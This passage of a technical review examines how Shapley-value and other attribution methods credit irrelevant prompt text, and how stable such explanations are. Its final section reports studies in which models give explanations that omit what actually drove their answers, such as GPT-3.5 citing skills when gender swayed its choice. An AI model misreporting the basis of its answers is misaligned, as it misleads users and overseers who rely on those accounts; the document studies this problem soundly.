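| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |

In code writing, nonsense sentences received average credit of between 0.010 and 0.029 from FeatureSHAP and between 0.044 and 0.102 from TokenSHAP. FeatureSHAP's median credit for irrelevant features was zero for every model, task and kind of noise.

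The filter may have produced most of these results. An unchanged output shows only that the injected feature has a leave-one-out credit of zero. Its Shapley value can still be positive, as in the two-feature game, so a method could fail this test because it calculated Shapley values exactly.

FeatureSHAP passes partly because of how it samples. Vitale and colleagues describe the scores as exact, but they also set the sampling ratio to zero, which in TokenSHAP's procedure means removing only one feature at a time. Each feature's score is then the average similarity of the outputs that kept it, minus the similarity of the output that lost it. Suppose that removing A leaves a similarity of 0.2 to the original output, removing B leaves 0.6, and removing the injected sentence leaves 1. The scores are

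A: (0.6 + 1)/2 − 0.2 = 0.6

B: (0.2 + 1)/2 − 0.6 = 0

injected sentence: (0.2 + 0.6)/2 − 1 = −0.6

The injected sentence must rank last or tie for last, because no similarity can exceed 1. FeatureSHAP's final scores run from 0 to 1, so rescaling presumably sets the lowest score to zero. If Vitale and colleagues computed the Noise Scores this way, the test mostly confirms the condition they used to select the cases. Exact Shapley values would be less likely to produce medians of exactly zero, because they average over many shorter prompts where the sentence could have some effect.

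The comparison with TokenSHAP is also uneven. FeatureSHAP removes the whole injected sentence, and the filter guarantees that this removal doesn't change the output. TokenSHAP removes single tokens, and a sentence about zebras with one word missing might change the output even though the complete sentence does not. Vitale and colleagues then add up the credits of all the tokens in the sentence.

A method can also do well on this test by recognizing task-irrelevant text, without measuring influence. GPT-5-mini never ran the model it was explaining, yet its Noise Scores came close to FeatureSHAP's. When it explained GPT-4.1-Nano, its average was lower than FeatureSHAP's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Vitale and colleagues point out that a model like GPT-5-mini can spot injected text because the text doesn't fit the rest of the prompt.

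The filter also discards every prompt whose output changed when a nonsense sentence was added, which was most of them. Of the roughly 990 code-writing prompts short enough to include, the output stayed identical for 127 (about 13%) with GPT-4.1-Nano and 395 (about 40%) with Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Many of the changes may have been trivial, such as a new variable name, and some may have come from variation between runs. But where the nonsense sentence did change the code, FeatureSHAP should have given it credit, and the Noise Score cannot show whether it did.

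A stricter test would check that the injected feature changes nothing in every combination of the other features. With six features in total, that takes 32 pairs of prompts, and with twelve it takes 2,048. The test should also include irrelevant text that is known to change the output, to catch methods that give zero credit to anything that looks out of place.

### Mohammadi's audit

Mohammadi applies Shapley values to prompts without assuming that irrelevant text should receive zero credit. The 2026 revision measures how much of a model's choice between two products depends on the products and how much on the way the question presents them. It covers four open-weight models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B) and sixteen questions each on flights, hotels and smartphones.

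The main example offers flight A for $200 with a travel time of 5 hours, and flight B for $350 with a travel time of 2 hours. The model must answer with a single letter. The score is the log-odds of answering A:

f = ln [ P(A) / P(B) ]

It is zero when the letters are equally probable, positive when A is more probable and negative when B is. Mohammadi reads the probabilities directly from the models, so the scores contain no noise from sampled answers.

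Simple insertions can change the score. Four zero-width spaces after the question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing flight A from 0.438 to 0.531, or about 0.37 in log-odds, making A the more probable answer. A fifth space brought the probability to exactly 0.500. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Adding blank lines also made Gemma 4 31B's log-odds vary over a range of 5.19, but the effect was hard to see in its probability of choosing A, which changed many times over without ever rising above one in a thousand.

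The *edit game* divides credit among changes to a complete question. For the flight question, the players are ten edits that keep the meaning, such as writing "these" for "the following" or putting a semicolon after each price, and one edit that changes the price of flight A by $150. The reference is the unedited question. Eleven players give 2,048 versions, and Mohammadi ran them all, so the Shapley values are exact.

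For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions, ignoring the sign of each credit. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than the edits on three quarters of the questions. The edits also changed the effect of the price. For Muse Glimmer, raising the price of flight A lowered the score by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after all ten edits.

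One of these edits, putting both flights on one line, raised Muse Glimmer's score by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered it by 0.38 when it was the last of the ten. Its Shapley value was −0.08 because its positive and negative effects mostly averaged out.

The *word game* divides the credit for a single prompt among its words. The flight question has 49 players, counting each price, travel time and line break as one. An underscore replaces each missing word, so the reference is mostly a row of underscores. Since 2⁴⁹ sets are far too many to run, Mohammadi estimates the Shapley values from 1,000 random orders, which takes up to 50,000 prompts per question.

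The *attribute share* summarizes the result. It is the share of all credit, ignoring signs, that goes to the four prices and travel times:

share = Σ |φᵢ| over the four attribute values / Σ |φᵢ| over all pieces

On the flight questions, the four values' median share of the credit ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. An equal split across all 49 pieces would give the four values 8.2%. For Muse Glimmer, the answer instruction alone received a median of 40.1% of the credit.

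The models' choices depend on the flights more than these figures suggest. On the ten questions where one flight was at least as good in every respect and better in one, all four models chose the better flight every time, with a probability above 0.9. Mohammadi therefore also reports, beside each Shapley value, the effect of adding a piece alone to the row of underscores and the leave-one-out effect in the full prompt. The table gives some of these numbers for Muse Glimmer, in log-odds towards flight A.

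| Piece of the prompt | Added alone | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | +0.25 | +1.88 | +0.19 |
| "5 hours" (flight A) | +0.25 | −1.94 | −0.20 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.25 | +1.50 | −0.03 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | +0.06 | −2.31 | −0.37 |
| "B." at the end of the instruction | −4.94 | −2.00 | −1.30 |

In the full prompt, the high price of flight B pushes the model towards flight A, as it should. But the price's Shapley value is slightly negative, because the average includes thousands of prompts in which "$350" is surrounded by underscores and nothing shows what costs $350.

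A feature can also have a large effect but receive little credit. The sentence "You are a consumer" nearly cancelled Gemma 4 12B's preference for the cheaper flight but received only 1.0% of the credit. Meanwhile, the attribute share rose from 21.2% to 33.5%, so the sentence seems to have worked mainly by changing how the model used the rest of the prompt.

### How players and references change the share

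The attribute share depends heavily on how the experimenter divides the prompt. For Qwen on the flight questions, the median was 19.1% with 49 players. It rose to 40.8% when Mohammadi grouped the words into ten phrases, such as "costs $200", because the price then shared a player with the words around it. It was 64.7% when the four values were separate players and everything else was pooled into one.

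Pooling can raise the share because opposite credits cancel inside a player. Suppose a price has a credit of +1, one context word has +1, another has −1, and the pieces don't interact. The price has a third of the total absolute credit. If the two context words are pooled into one player, their credits cancel and the price has all of it, although the model has not changed. When pieces interact, pooling can also lower the share.

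The choice of reference can also cause words to receive credit even when rewording a readable question has no effect. In one of Mohammadi's hypothetical examples, a model's score for any readable question depends only on the price and is 1 with the price and 0 without it. But when underscores replace the other words, the score is some negative number, say −4, with or without the price. The price then contributes 0 if it is added before the words and 1 if it is added after them, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The words contribute 4 or 5, so theirs is 4.5. The attribute share is therefore 0.5/5, or 10%.

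A low attribute share is therefore weak evidence that a model is ignoring the products. Mohammadi tried other references, replacing missing words with nothing or with random tokens, and other scales for the score. Qwen's median stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%, but these references are unreadable too, so the check doesn't remove the problem. The edit game avoids it because every version is a complete question. That makes the edit game a better fit for testing whether a line about chocolate affects a risk score, with the line as one of the edits and the profile kept readable.

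### What survives random sampling

Most users of a language model see sampled text rather than exact probabilities, so the same set of features can give a different score each time. This breaks some of the Shapley value's guarantees, and Naudot and colleagues worked out which ones. One guarantee is efficiency, which means that the credits add up to the difference between the full prompt's score and the empty prompt's. Another is symmetry, which means that two features with identical effects in every combination get equal credit.

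| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Zero for a null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new sample each time | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, stored scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails because the calculation uses each intermediate score more than once. In the two-feature game, *v*(A) raises A's credit and lowers N's, and the two effects should cancel in the total. If the software reruns the model for each use and gets 2.2 and then 1.8, half the difference, 0.2, remains in the total. Storing and reusing the first result restores the cancellation and, for ten features, reduces the number of runs from 10,240 to 1,024.

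The sliding window saves more runs by calculating Shapley values within a small group of neighbouring features while keeping all the others in the prompt. Two features with identical effects can then receive different credit because they have different neighbours.

The guarantee for null players is weaker than the table suggests. Naudot and colleagues guarantee zero credit only if adding the feature never changes the observed scores. With random sampling, those scores nearly always change a little. Suppose that N has no effect on the model's average score, but the stored results happen to be 0 with neither feature, 0.2 with N alone, 2 with A alone and 2.2 with both. N then gets a credit of 0.2. The method has divided these numbers correctly, but they include noise.

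Credits therefore have a noise floor, just as outputs do. If each stored score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of *s*, a null player's credit in the two-feature game has a variance of 4 × (½)² × s² = s², so its typical error is as large as a single run's. With ten features, the Shapley value averages over 1,024 scores, and the error falls to about 0.22*s*. Using the same 1,024 runs for leave-one-out, about 93 for each of its eleven prompts, would reduce the error to about 0.15*s*. Leave-one-out is therefore more precise for someone who only wants to know whether chocolate matters in the full profile.

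Naudot and colleagues warn that stored scores can make a model seem less random than it is. Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise but doesn't restore efficiency if the software computes a new average each time. Averaging several runs for each set of features and storing that average reduces the noise and restores efficiency, but it requires more runs.

Sampling the orders, as Mohammadi does, is much safer than sampling the outputs. In any single order, the contributions add up exactly to the total, and a null player contributes nothing. Both properties still hold after averaging over 1,000 orders, as long as the scores are fixed. The remaining error in the credits was small, with standard errors of at most 0.05 for the words in the table above. TokenSHAP's shortcut doesn't guarantee either property. In the example with A, B and the injected sentence, the sentence would score −0.6 before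 rescaling even if it were a null player.

### What an attribution should declare

Generated text adds another choice, because each token that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Nguyen argues that a credit has no fixed meaning until the researcher declares five things, which together form an "attribution contract":

- the model score that the credits divide, such as a probability or a log-odds
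- what stays fixed during the calculation
- the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole answer
- the process that generates the output
- the features that can receive credit

The conclusion can depend on which features are allowed to receive credit. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a mixture-of-experts model's answers to 120 factual questions. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own generated tokens received 29% and the question received 25%. These shares correctly describe what helped predict each next token, but Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to interpret them as showing how the prompt shaped the answer.

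The same error could make an irrelevant detail look harmless. Suppose a model writes "the patient may be eating for comfort" and then gives a risk score of 43. An attribution for the 43 may credit that sentence and give almost nothing to "likes chocolate" in the profile, even if the chocolate line is the reason the model wrote the sentence. Holding the sentence fixed and dividing the credit only among the profile lines doesn't solve the problem, because it measures only the influence that bypasses the sentence. To capture the whole effect, the experimenter has to remove the chocolate line, let the model write a new answer and compare the scores.

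Nguyen's five items leave out the reference, which is the input that stands for "nothing present". In Mohammadi's hypothetical example, the choice of reference alone reduced a decisive price's share of the credit to 10%. Mohammadi asks researchers to declare the reference, along with the players, the scale and the uncertainty. If the chocolate line receives a credit of +3 measured against the same profile without the line, adding the line raises the score a doctor would see by 3. If the reference is an empty profile instead, the +3 is an average over many profiles that no doctor would write.

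## How far the credit of the original features shifts

Even if an irrelevant line gets little credit itself, it can change how credit is divided among the original features. A psychiatrist reading the explanation would then see a different reason for the same risk score.

This worry comes from research on image classifiers. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) subtracted 1 from every pixel value in pictures of handwritten digits and adjusted a network's first layer to cancel the change exactly. The network's outputs and gradients stayed the same, but multiplying the gradients by the pixel values, a common way to calculate credit, gave a different map of the important pixels. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) showed that two similar images with the same prediction can get very different explanations.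 Feng and colleagues (2018) extended the concern to text, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018).

### One ranking before and after

Suppose a model gives a risk score of 5 to an empty profile and 40 to a profile with five features. Adding the chocolate line leaves the score at 40 but changes the Shapley values.

| Feature | Credit before | Credit after |
|---|---|---|
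| Diagnosis | 15 | 13 |
| Past admission | 9 | 7 |
| Sleep | 8 | 10 |
| Age | 2 | 1.5 |
| Job | 1 | 0.5 |
| Likes chocolate | not present | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 35 |

The second profile has one more feature than the first, so the two lists of credits differ in length. The simplest solution is to compare each of the five original features' credit across the two profiles and report chocolate's credit separately. When the features are words, the experimenter also has to match them by their place in the original text, because a line inserted at the top moves every later word and a word such as "sleep" may occur twice.

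Shapley values must sum to 35 both with and without chocolate, so the 3 points credited to chocolate come from the original five features, whose total falls to 32. Dividing each feature's credit by the total for the original five removes this effect. The diagnosis's share then falls from 43% to 41%, so most of the credit it lost was its proportional part of the 3 points. Sleep's share rises from 23% to 31%, so it did gain credit relative to the other original features. Leave-one-out credits have no fixed total, so chocolate can gain credit without any other feature losing some.

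Three common metrics use only the order of the features:

- The *top-token flip rate* is the share of cases in which the feature with the most credit changes. The diagnosis stays first here, so there is no flip.
- *Top-k overlap* compares the *k* features with the most credit in each list, usually by dividing the number in both lists by the number in either. For the top three, it is 3/3 = 1.
- *Rank correlation* compares the whole order. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where *d* is the change in a feature's rank and *n* is the number of features. Sleep and past admission swap places, so it is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

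None of these measures would register a drop in the diagnosis's credit from 15 to 10.5, because the diagnosis would still rank first. The flip rate also misses any change below first place, and top-*k* overlap misses any reordering within the top *k*. Top-*k* overlap also depends on the choice of *k* and on whether chocolate is included. With all six features and *k* = 4, chocolate pushes age out of the top four and the overlap falls to 3/5.

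Rank correlation covers every feature but gives a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top. If age and job had changed places instead, the correlation would also be 0.9. In a long prompt, hundreds of words may have credits close to zero, and their order is mostly noise. Changes in that order can lower the correlation even when the important words keep their ranks.

### Ratios of change

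Other metrics use the size of the shift and divide it by the size of whatever caused it. The local Lipschitz ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in 2018, is

max ‖e − e′‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here *x* and *x*′ are two inputs written as lists of numbers, *e* and *e*′ are their credits, and the bars stand for the length of the difference. The maximum runs over inputs near *x* that get the same predicted label. A high ratio means a small change in the input can cause a large change in the explanation.

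This ratio leaves out the model's own behaviour, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed three replacements, all based on the relative change in each credit. *Relative input stability* divides that change by the relative change in the input, and *relative representation stability* divides it by the relative change in the model's internal values. *Relative output stability* divides it by the change in the output's logits:

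max ‖(e − e′) / e‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε)

The function *h* gives the logits, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite their names, all three measure *instability*, so higher values are worse.

Relative changes allow comparison between methods that give credit on different scales, but they also inflate changes in tiny credits. In the example, the diagnosis loses 13% of its credit and the job loses 50%. The list of relative changes has a length of about 0.665, and the job contributes more than half of the squared length, although it lost only half a point. The calculation is impossible if any feature starts with zero credit.

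The denominator is a bigger problem for tests with irrelevant text, which ideally doesn't change the output at all. If the logits move by 0.01, relative output stability in the example is 0.665/0.01 = 66.5. If they move by 0.0001, it is 6,650, although the credits have shifted by the same amount. In *From Movements to Metrics*, Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024) tested explanations for a network that recognizes human actions from the positions of body joints. Their values for relative output stability were on the order of ten million because the network's output hardly changed. If the output doesn't change at all, the result depends on the choice of ε. It is safer to report the changes in the credits and the output separately.

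The ratios that compare inputs have a more basic problem when text is added, because a six-line profile produces a longer list of numbers than a five-line profile, and lists of different lengths cannot be subtracted. Relative output stability avoids this problem, and so does relative representation stability if the internal values come from a single position, such as the last token.

Agarwal and colleagues compared seven ways of assigning credit to input features, including random scores, on small models that predicted income, credit risk or bail decisions. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the measures based on representations and outputs, by an average of 12.7%. Each ratio is the maximum over the 50 altered inputs tried per case. Trying more inputs can raise the ratio but never lower it, so studies that used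 different numbers of them are hard to compare.

### Noise in the credits

Many attribution methods use random sampling, so a ranking can change between two runs on the same prompt. If each credit in the example had a standard deviation of 1 between runs, with normal and independent errors, sleep would outrank past admission in about 24% of single runs even without chocolate in the profile. The swap in the table could therefore easily be noise.

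Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, estimate how many of the top ranks can be relied on. They run a method 50 times on the same input and compare the spread of one feature's credits with the spread of another's. Their distance *d* is 0 when the two distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart,

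d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ / 2σ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For the diagnosis and past admission, with credits of 15 and 9, *z* is 3 and *d* is 0.999. For past admission and sleep, with credits of 9 and 8, *z* is 0.5 and *d* is only 0.55.

A ranking is *k-stable* if *k* is the largest number of top features that are all at least a chosen distance apart. With a minimum distance of 0.9, the example has *k* = 2, because the diagnosis and past admission are far enough apart but past admission and sleep are not. This definition slightly overstates stability, since sleep might well belong in second place and only first place is secure.

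Conti and colleagues also found that *k* falls as more features share the same range of credits, because the credits of neighbouring features in the ranking get closer together. A long profile will therefore tend to have a less reliable ranking than a short one, even if the added lines have no effect on the model. Their data were synthetic or came from ordinary tables, but the same procedure could give the noise floor for a ranking of the features in a prompt.

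### Flip rates under rewording

The largest of these tests on language models is in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the pseudo-word experiments. They tested six models that classify short film comments, news stories and long film reviews. Two of them, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which read a whole text at once and output a label. The other four, from the Qwen and Llama families, are decoders, which write text token by token.

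The researchers measured each word's importance by leave-one-out credit, which is how much the probability of the predicted label changes when that word is removed. They then altered the text and checked whether the most important word stayed the same. They swapped or deleted characters, replaced words with synonyms, deleted or shuffled words, or translated the text into German and back. Most changes affected 5%, 10% or 20% of the text. With 200 texts for each model and dataset and 18 combinations of change and severity, they tested 64,800 cases.

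| Model | Parameters | Flip rate | Flip rate when the label stayed the same | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

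The average flip rate was 73% lower for decoders than for encoders. Among the decoders, it was 44% lower for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the two smallest. The encoders almost always kept the same label, so in nearly half of their cases the explanation changed but the label did not.

The comparison can't show that being a decoder makes a model more stable, because the smallest decoder has more than fifty times as many parameters as either encoder, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. RoBERTa's label did not change on any dataset, even though some texts had lost a fifth of their words. A classifier that gave every text the same label would also never change its label, so it would help to see each model's accuracy next to these figures.

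Some of the decoders' stability could come from how the study handled ties. A large model may be so confident that removing any one word leaves the probability of its label at 1.00. Every word then has an importance of zero. If the software breaks ties by choosing the leftmost word, as the paper suggests, the same word can rank first before and after the change only because of its position. Looking only at cases where the label stayed the same doesn't remove these ties.

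Flip rates depended heavily on the type of change. Deleting words gave rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders. Some of these flips were unavoidable, since deleting words at random will sometimes delete the most important one. Averaged over the three severities, this would happen in up to about 12% of cases, which is more than half the decoders' rate. Synonyms and translation gave flip rates of only 0.02 to 0.03 for both types of model. That is surprisingly low for translation, which should often replace the most important word unless most sentences came back nearly unchanged.

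These changes all alter the wording of a text or remove part of it, and none adds a fact. The flip rates therefore show how explanations respond to typos and edits, but not to an added line about chocolate. A typo in "bipolar" damages evidence that the model needs, while the chocolate line leaves that evidence intact, so a model could be stable under one change and unstable under the other.

### Crediting only unique information

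In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested added text in the form of repeated and overlapping passages. Their method, RISE, is meant to keep such repetition from distorting an explanation. It credits each unit of the prompt, such as an instruction or a retrieved passage, only with information that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply.

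The method uses conditional mutual information. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the conditional version measures how much uncertainty remains to be reduced once other things are known. For unit Cᵢ and output T,

Δᵢ = I(Cᵢ ; T | all other units)

and RISE divides each Δᵢ by the sum of them all, so that the scores add up to 1. This information is an average over many prompts in which the units vary. For a single fixed profile, nothing varies and there is no uncertainty to reduce. The scores also can't be negative, so RISE cannot show that a line lowered the risk.

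The paper claims that if a prompt contains a unit and an exact copy of it, both get a score of zero. This follows from the formula, because each copy supplies everything the other could add. The paper also claims that adding a redundant unit leaves the scores of all the original units unchanged.

The two claims contradict each other whenever the copied unit was informative. Suppose the diagnosis has a Δ of 0.6 and sleep has 0.4, which gives them RISE scores of 60% and 40%. If someone then repeats the diagnosis, the second claim implies that the diagnosis should keep its 60% because the copy is redundant, but the first implies that the diagnosis and its copy both get zero. Sleep would still have a Δ of 0.4 and would be the only unit with a nonzero Δ, so its score would rise to 100%.

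The second claim needs a stronger condition. The new unit must add nothing about the output once the original units are known, and it must also be unable to stand in for any of them. A line unrelated to both the profile and the output would meet this condition, so RISE may behave well with a truly irrelevant detail. The claim fails for copies and paraphrases, which are the cases Sengupta and colleagues designed the method to handle.

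The RISE paper tested this by adding duplicates, paraphrases and overlapping passages to 20 reading-comprehension prompts, scoring explanations only when the model's output stayed the same. The rank correlation between the credits before and after the additions was 0.31 for RISE, 0.68 for a method based on attention and 0.81 for one that removes parts of the prompt. Yet the abstract says that RISE gives more stable explanations than methods that remove parts of the prompt. The results section calls RISE's low correlation expected, because the method deliberately moves credit away from repeated text. That aim is reasonable, but it is inconsistent with a guarantee that the original scores stay the same.

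In a further test with GPT-2, RISE and leave-one-out, which removes one unit at a time, had the same averages and standard deviations on both measures. The version of RISE used there may have been equivalent to leave-one-out. In another example, removing parts of the prompt gave 92% of the credit to the question, while a simplified version of RISE gave it almost none. Sengupta and colleagues consider the lower credit an improvement, since the question is needed whatever the evidence is. But someone who wants to know what an answer depended on would expect the question to get credit.

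### Guarantees about predictions

Some researchers try to guarantee that an explanation is sufficient instead of measuring how far credit shifts. They treat an explanation as a set of selected features, often the quarter with the most credit, and mask the rest. The explanation is stable if the model makes the same prediction from the selected features alone and keeps making it as masked features return.

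Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, offer a *hard* guarantee that restoring any set of up to *r* masked features cannot change the prediction. Checking every set is usually impossible, since 30 masked words can be restored in more than a billion combinations. They avoid checking every set by replacing the model with a smoothed version, which averages the original model's predictions over many copies of the input. Each copy keeps each feature with probability λ and otherwise masks it.

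Smoothing limits the effect of any single feature. A feature that is present in only a fraction λ of the copies can change the averaged probability of a label by at most λ. If g₁ is the probability of the most likely label and g₂ that of the runner-up, one returning feature can lower g₁ by λ and raise g₂ by λ, which closes the gap by at most 2λ. The prediction is therefore safe for up to

r = (g₁ − g₂) / 2λ

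returning features. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and λ = 1/4, *r* is 1.2, so the guarantee covers one feature. Even a perfectly confident model gets only two at this setting.

A smaller λ covers more features but hides more of the input, so accuracy falls. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not the original. It is also conservative, since Xue and colleagues often had to restore up to half of the image to find returning features that changed an image model's prediction. An explanation that selects every feature is trivially stable because no features are left to return, so a guarantee means little unless the explanation is short.

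Jin and colleagues replace the hard guarantee with a *soft* one that needs no smoothing. Their *stability rate* is the probability that the prediction stays the same when a random set of up to *r* masked features returns. To estimate it, they draw *N* random sets, run the model on each and count how often the prediction holds. The estimate is within *e* of the true rate with probability at least 1 − *d* if

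N ≥ ln(2/d) / (2e²)

For *d* = *e* = 0.05, this is ln(40)/0.005 ≈ 737.8, so 738 runs are enough. The number doesn't depend on the model or the length of the input.

Fewer runs are enough if the prediction holds in all of them. With N ≥ ln(d)/ln(1 − e), which is 59 runs for the same settings, one can be 95% confident that at most 5% of the sets would change the prediction. Jin and colleagues call this certifying hard stability, but it is weaker than the hard guarantee above because some sets may still change the prediction.

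The stability rate mostly describes the largest sets, because they far outnumber the smaller ones. With 30 masked words and *r* = 3, there are 4,060 sets of three words and only 466 smaller sets, so about 90% of the draws return exactly three words. The rate clearly separated better explanation methods from worse ones on images, but the methods were harder to tell apart on tweets classified by RoBERTa.

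Both guarantees cover only the return of masked parts of the original input, so they don't apply to "likes chocolate", which was never in the profile. The sampling argument would still work for new text, because it requires only independent draws and a yes-or-no result. An experimenter could draw 738 random combinations of irrelevant details from a fixed list, add each one to the profile and count how often the predicted label stays the same. The result would hold for that list and sampling method, but not for irrelevant text in general.

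### What credits can't reveal

The model may respond differently to the original features after the chocolate line is added, even if their credits stay the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that this is possible for a large class of attribution methods.

Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the output's change from a baseline. It is linear if, when the output is a sum of separate effects, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own effect. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

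A model with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the feature be hours of sleep, with 5 hours for this patient and 8 as the baseline. Completeness then fixes the credit as the score at 5 hours minus the score at 8. Consider three models that all give this patient a score of 40:

| Model | Score between 4 and 6 hours | Score at 8 hours | Credit for sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constant at 40 | 40 | 0 |
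| B | Constant at 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | Falls steeply from 60 to 20 | 40 | 0 |

Models A and B behave identically for anyone who sleeps about as much as this patient, but sleep gets different credit in each. Sleep gets the same credit in models A and C, although an extra half hour of sleep doesn't change A's output but changes C's a lot. By the theorem, any sufficiently flexible class of models contains such pairs, whatever local behaviour one wants to distinguish.

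Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any test that uses only the credits. If the test has to decide whether a model is sensitive to small changes in a feature, its worst-case rates of correctly recognizing sensitive and insensitive models add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin does just as well, with a rate of 0.5 on each. A test that uses the plain gradient instead can succeed if the changes are small enough.

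The result matters for attribution stability because adding the chocolate line in effect turns the model into a different function of the original features. The function might resemble model A without the line and model C with it, in which case the credits would match perfectly even though the model had become far more sensitive to sleep. A change from A to B would instead shift the credits by 20 points without changing how the model responds near this patient.

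These are worst cases, and real models might avoid them. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight datasets and used the credits to predict how the output would change when a feature changed. Shapley values and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Simpler local methods, such as gradients, sometimes did better on tables of data but not on images.

The theorem assumes features with a range of values, such as hours of sleep, so it doesn't directly apply to a line that is either present or absent. The underlying problem still occurs with such lines when features interact. In the earlier two-feature game, a line had a Shapley value of 0.5 although removing it from the full prompt changed nothing. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and testing it directly with repeated runs of the model. To learn whether chocolate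 changes the effect of sleep, an experimenter can vary the hours of sleep with and without the chocolate line and compare the two sets of scores.

A different impossibility result concerns retrained models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every feature. Training the same kind of model twice on such data can give one model that relies more on "sleeps three hours a night" and another, equally good, that relies more on "lies awake until dawn". A complete ranking has to put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking has to use the same order for both models, so the order is wrong for one of them.

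Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They suggest averaging the credits over at least 25 trained models and reporting a tie when two features can't be separated. People who use a commercial language model can't retrain it 25 times, but they can treat the two lines about sleep as a single feature. Otherwise, which of the two lines ranks higher may change when the developer releases a new version of the model, even if the profile stays the same.

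## Whether models report the influence of irrelevant information

People who use a chatbot seldom calculate Shapley values. Instead, they ask the model what its answer was based on. Its explanation needs a separate test because it need not match what influenced the answer. The model is likely to give the diagnosis a large weight and leave out chocolate whether or not chocolate mattered, since most writing about psychiatric risk would do the same.

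Training does little to correct this. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that pretraining rewards knowledge of the outside world, and that the usual later stages never reward a model for predicting how it would behave in a separate conversation. To report correctly whether the line about chocolate mattered, a model would in effect have to predict the score it would have given without it.

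Stated attributions can be wrong in two ways. An *omission* leaves out a detail that influenced the answer, as when the chocolate line raises the average score but the model's list doesn't include it. A *false attribution* assigns influence to a detail that had none, as when the line changes nothing but the list gives it −0.1. The weights that models gave to coffee and blood donation in the psychiatric audit could be false attributions or accurate reports, and the only way to tell is to run the models without those details.

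### Explanations that leave out the cause

An early check, from *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tests whether a model leaves anything out when it lists the words it needed for its answer. Software blacks out the listed words, and the model gets the same question in a new session, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. If the model can still answer, its list left out something sufficient for the answer. The check doesn't detect false attributions, because a list of every word in the text would pass.

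*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used tasks built with a known bias and found that models' step-by-step explanations left out its influence. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) found similar omissions in models that reason at length before answering.

In an example inspired by Turpin's work, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 in *Walk the Talk?* whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was more qualified for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. One explanation cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and another cited the older woman's experience. None of the explanations mentioned gender, which was irrelevant to the task but clearly influenced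 the choice.

### The removal test

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured both errors in eleven frontier models. They added a user's suggestion to each of 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, once suggesting the correct answer and once a wrong one. They prompted each model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge.

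To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, they ran the same question four times without it and counted how many answers still matched the suggestion. They classed the suggestion as influential if the model had followed it and at most one of the four answers matched. They classed it as non-influential if at least three matched or if the model had not followed it. They left out cases with exactly two matches.

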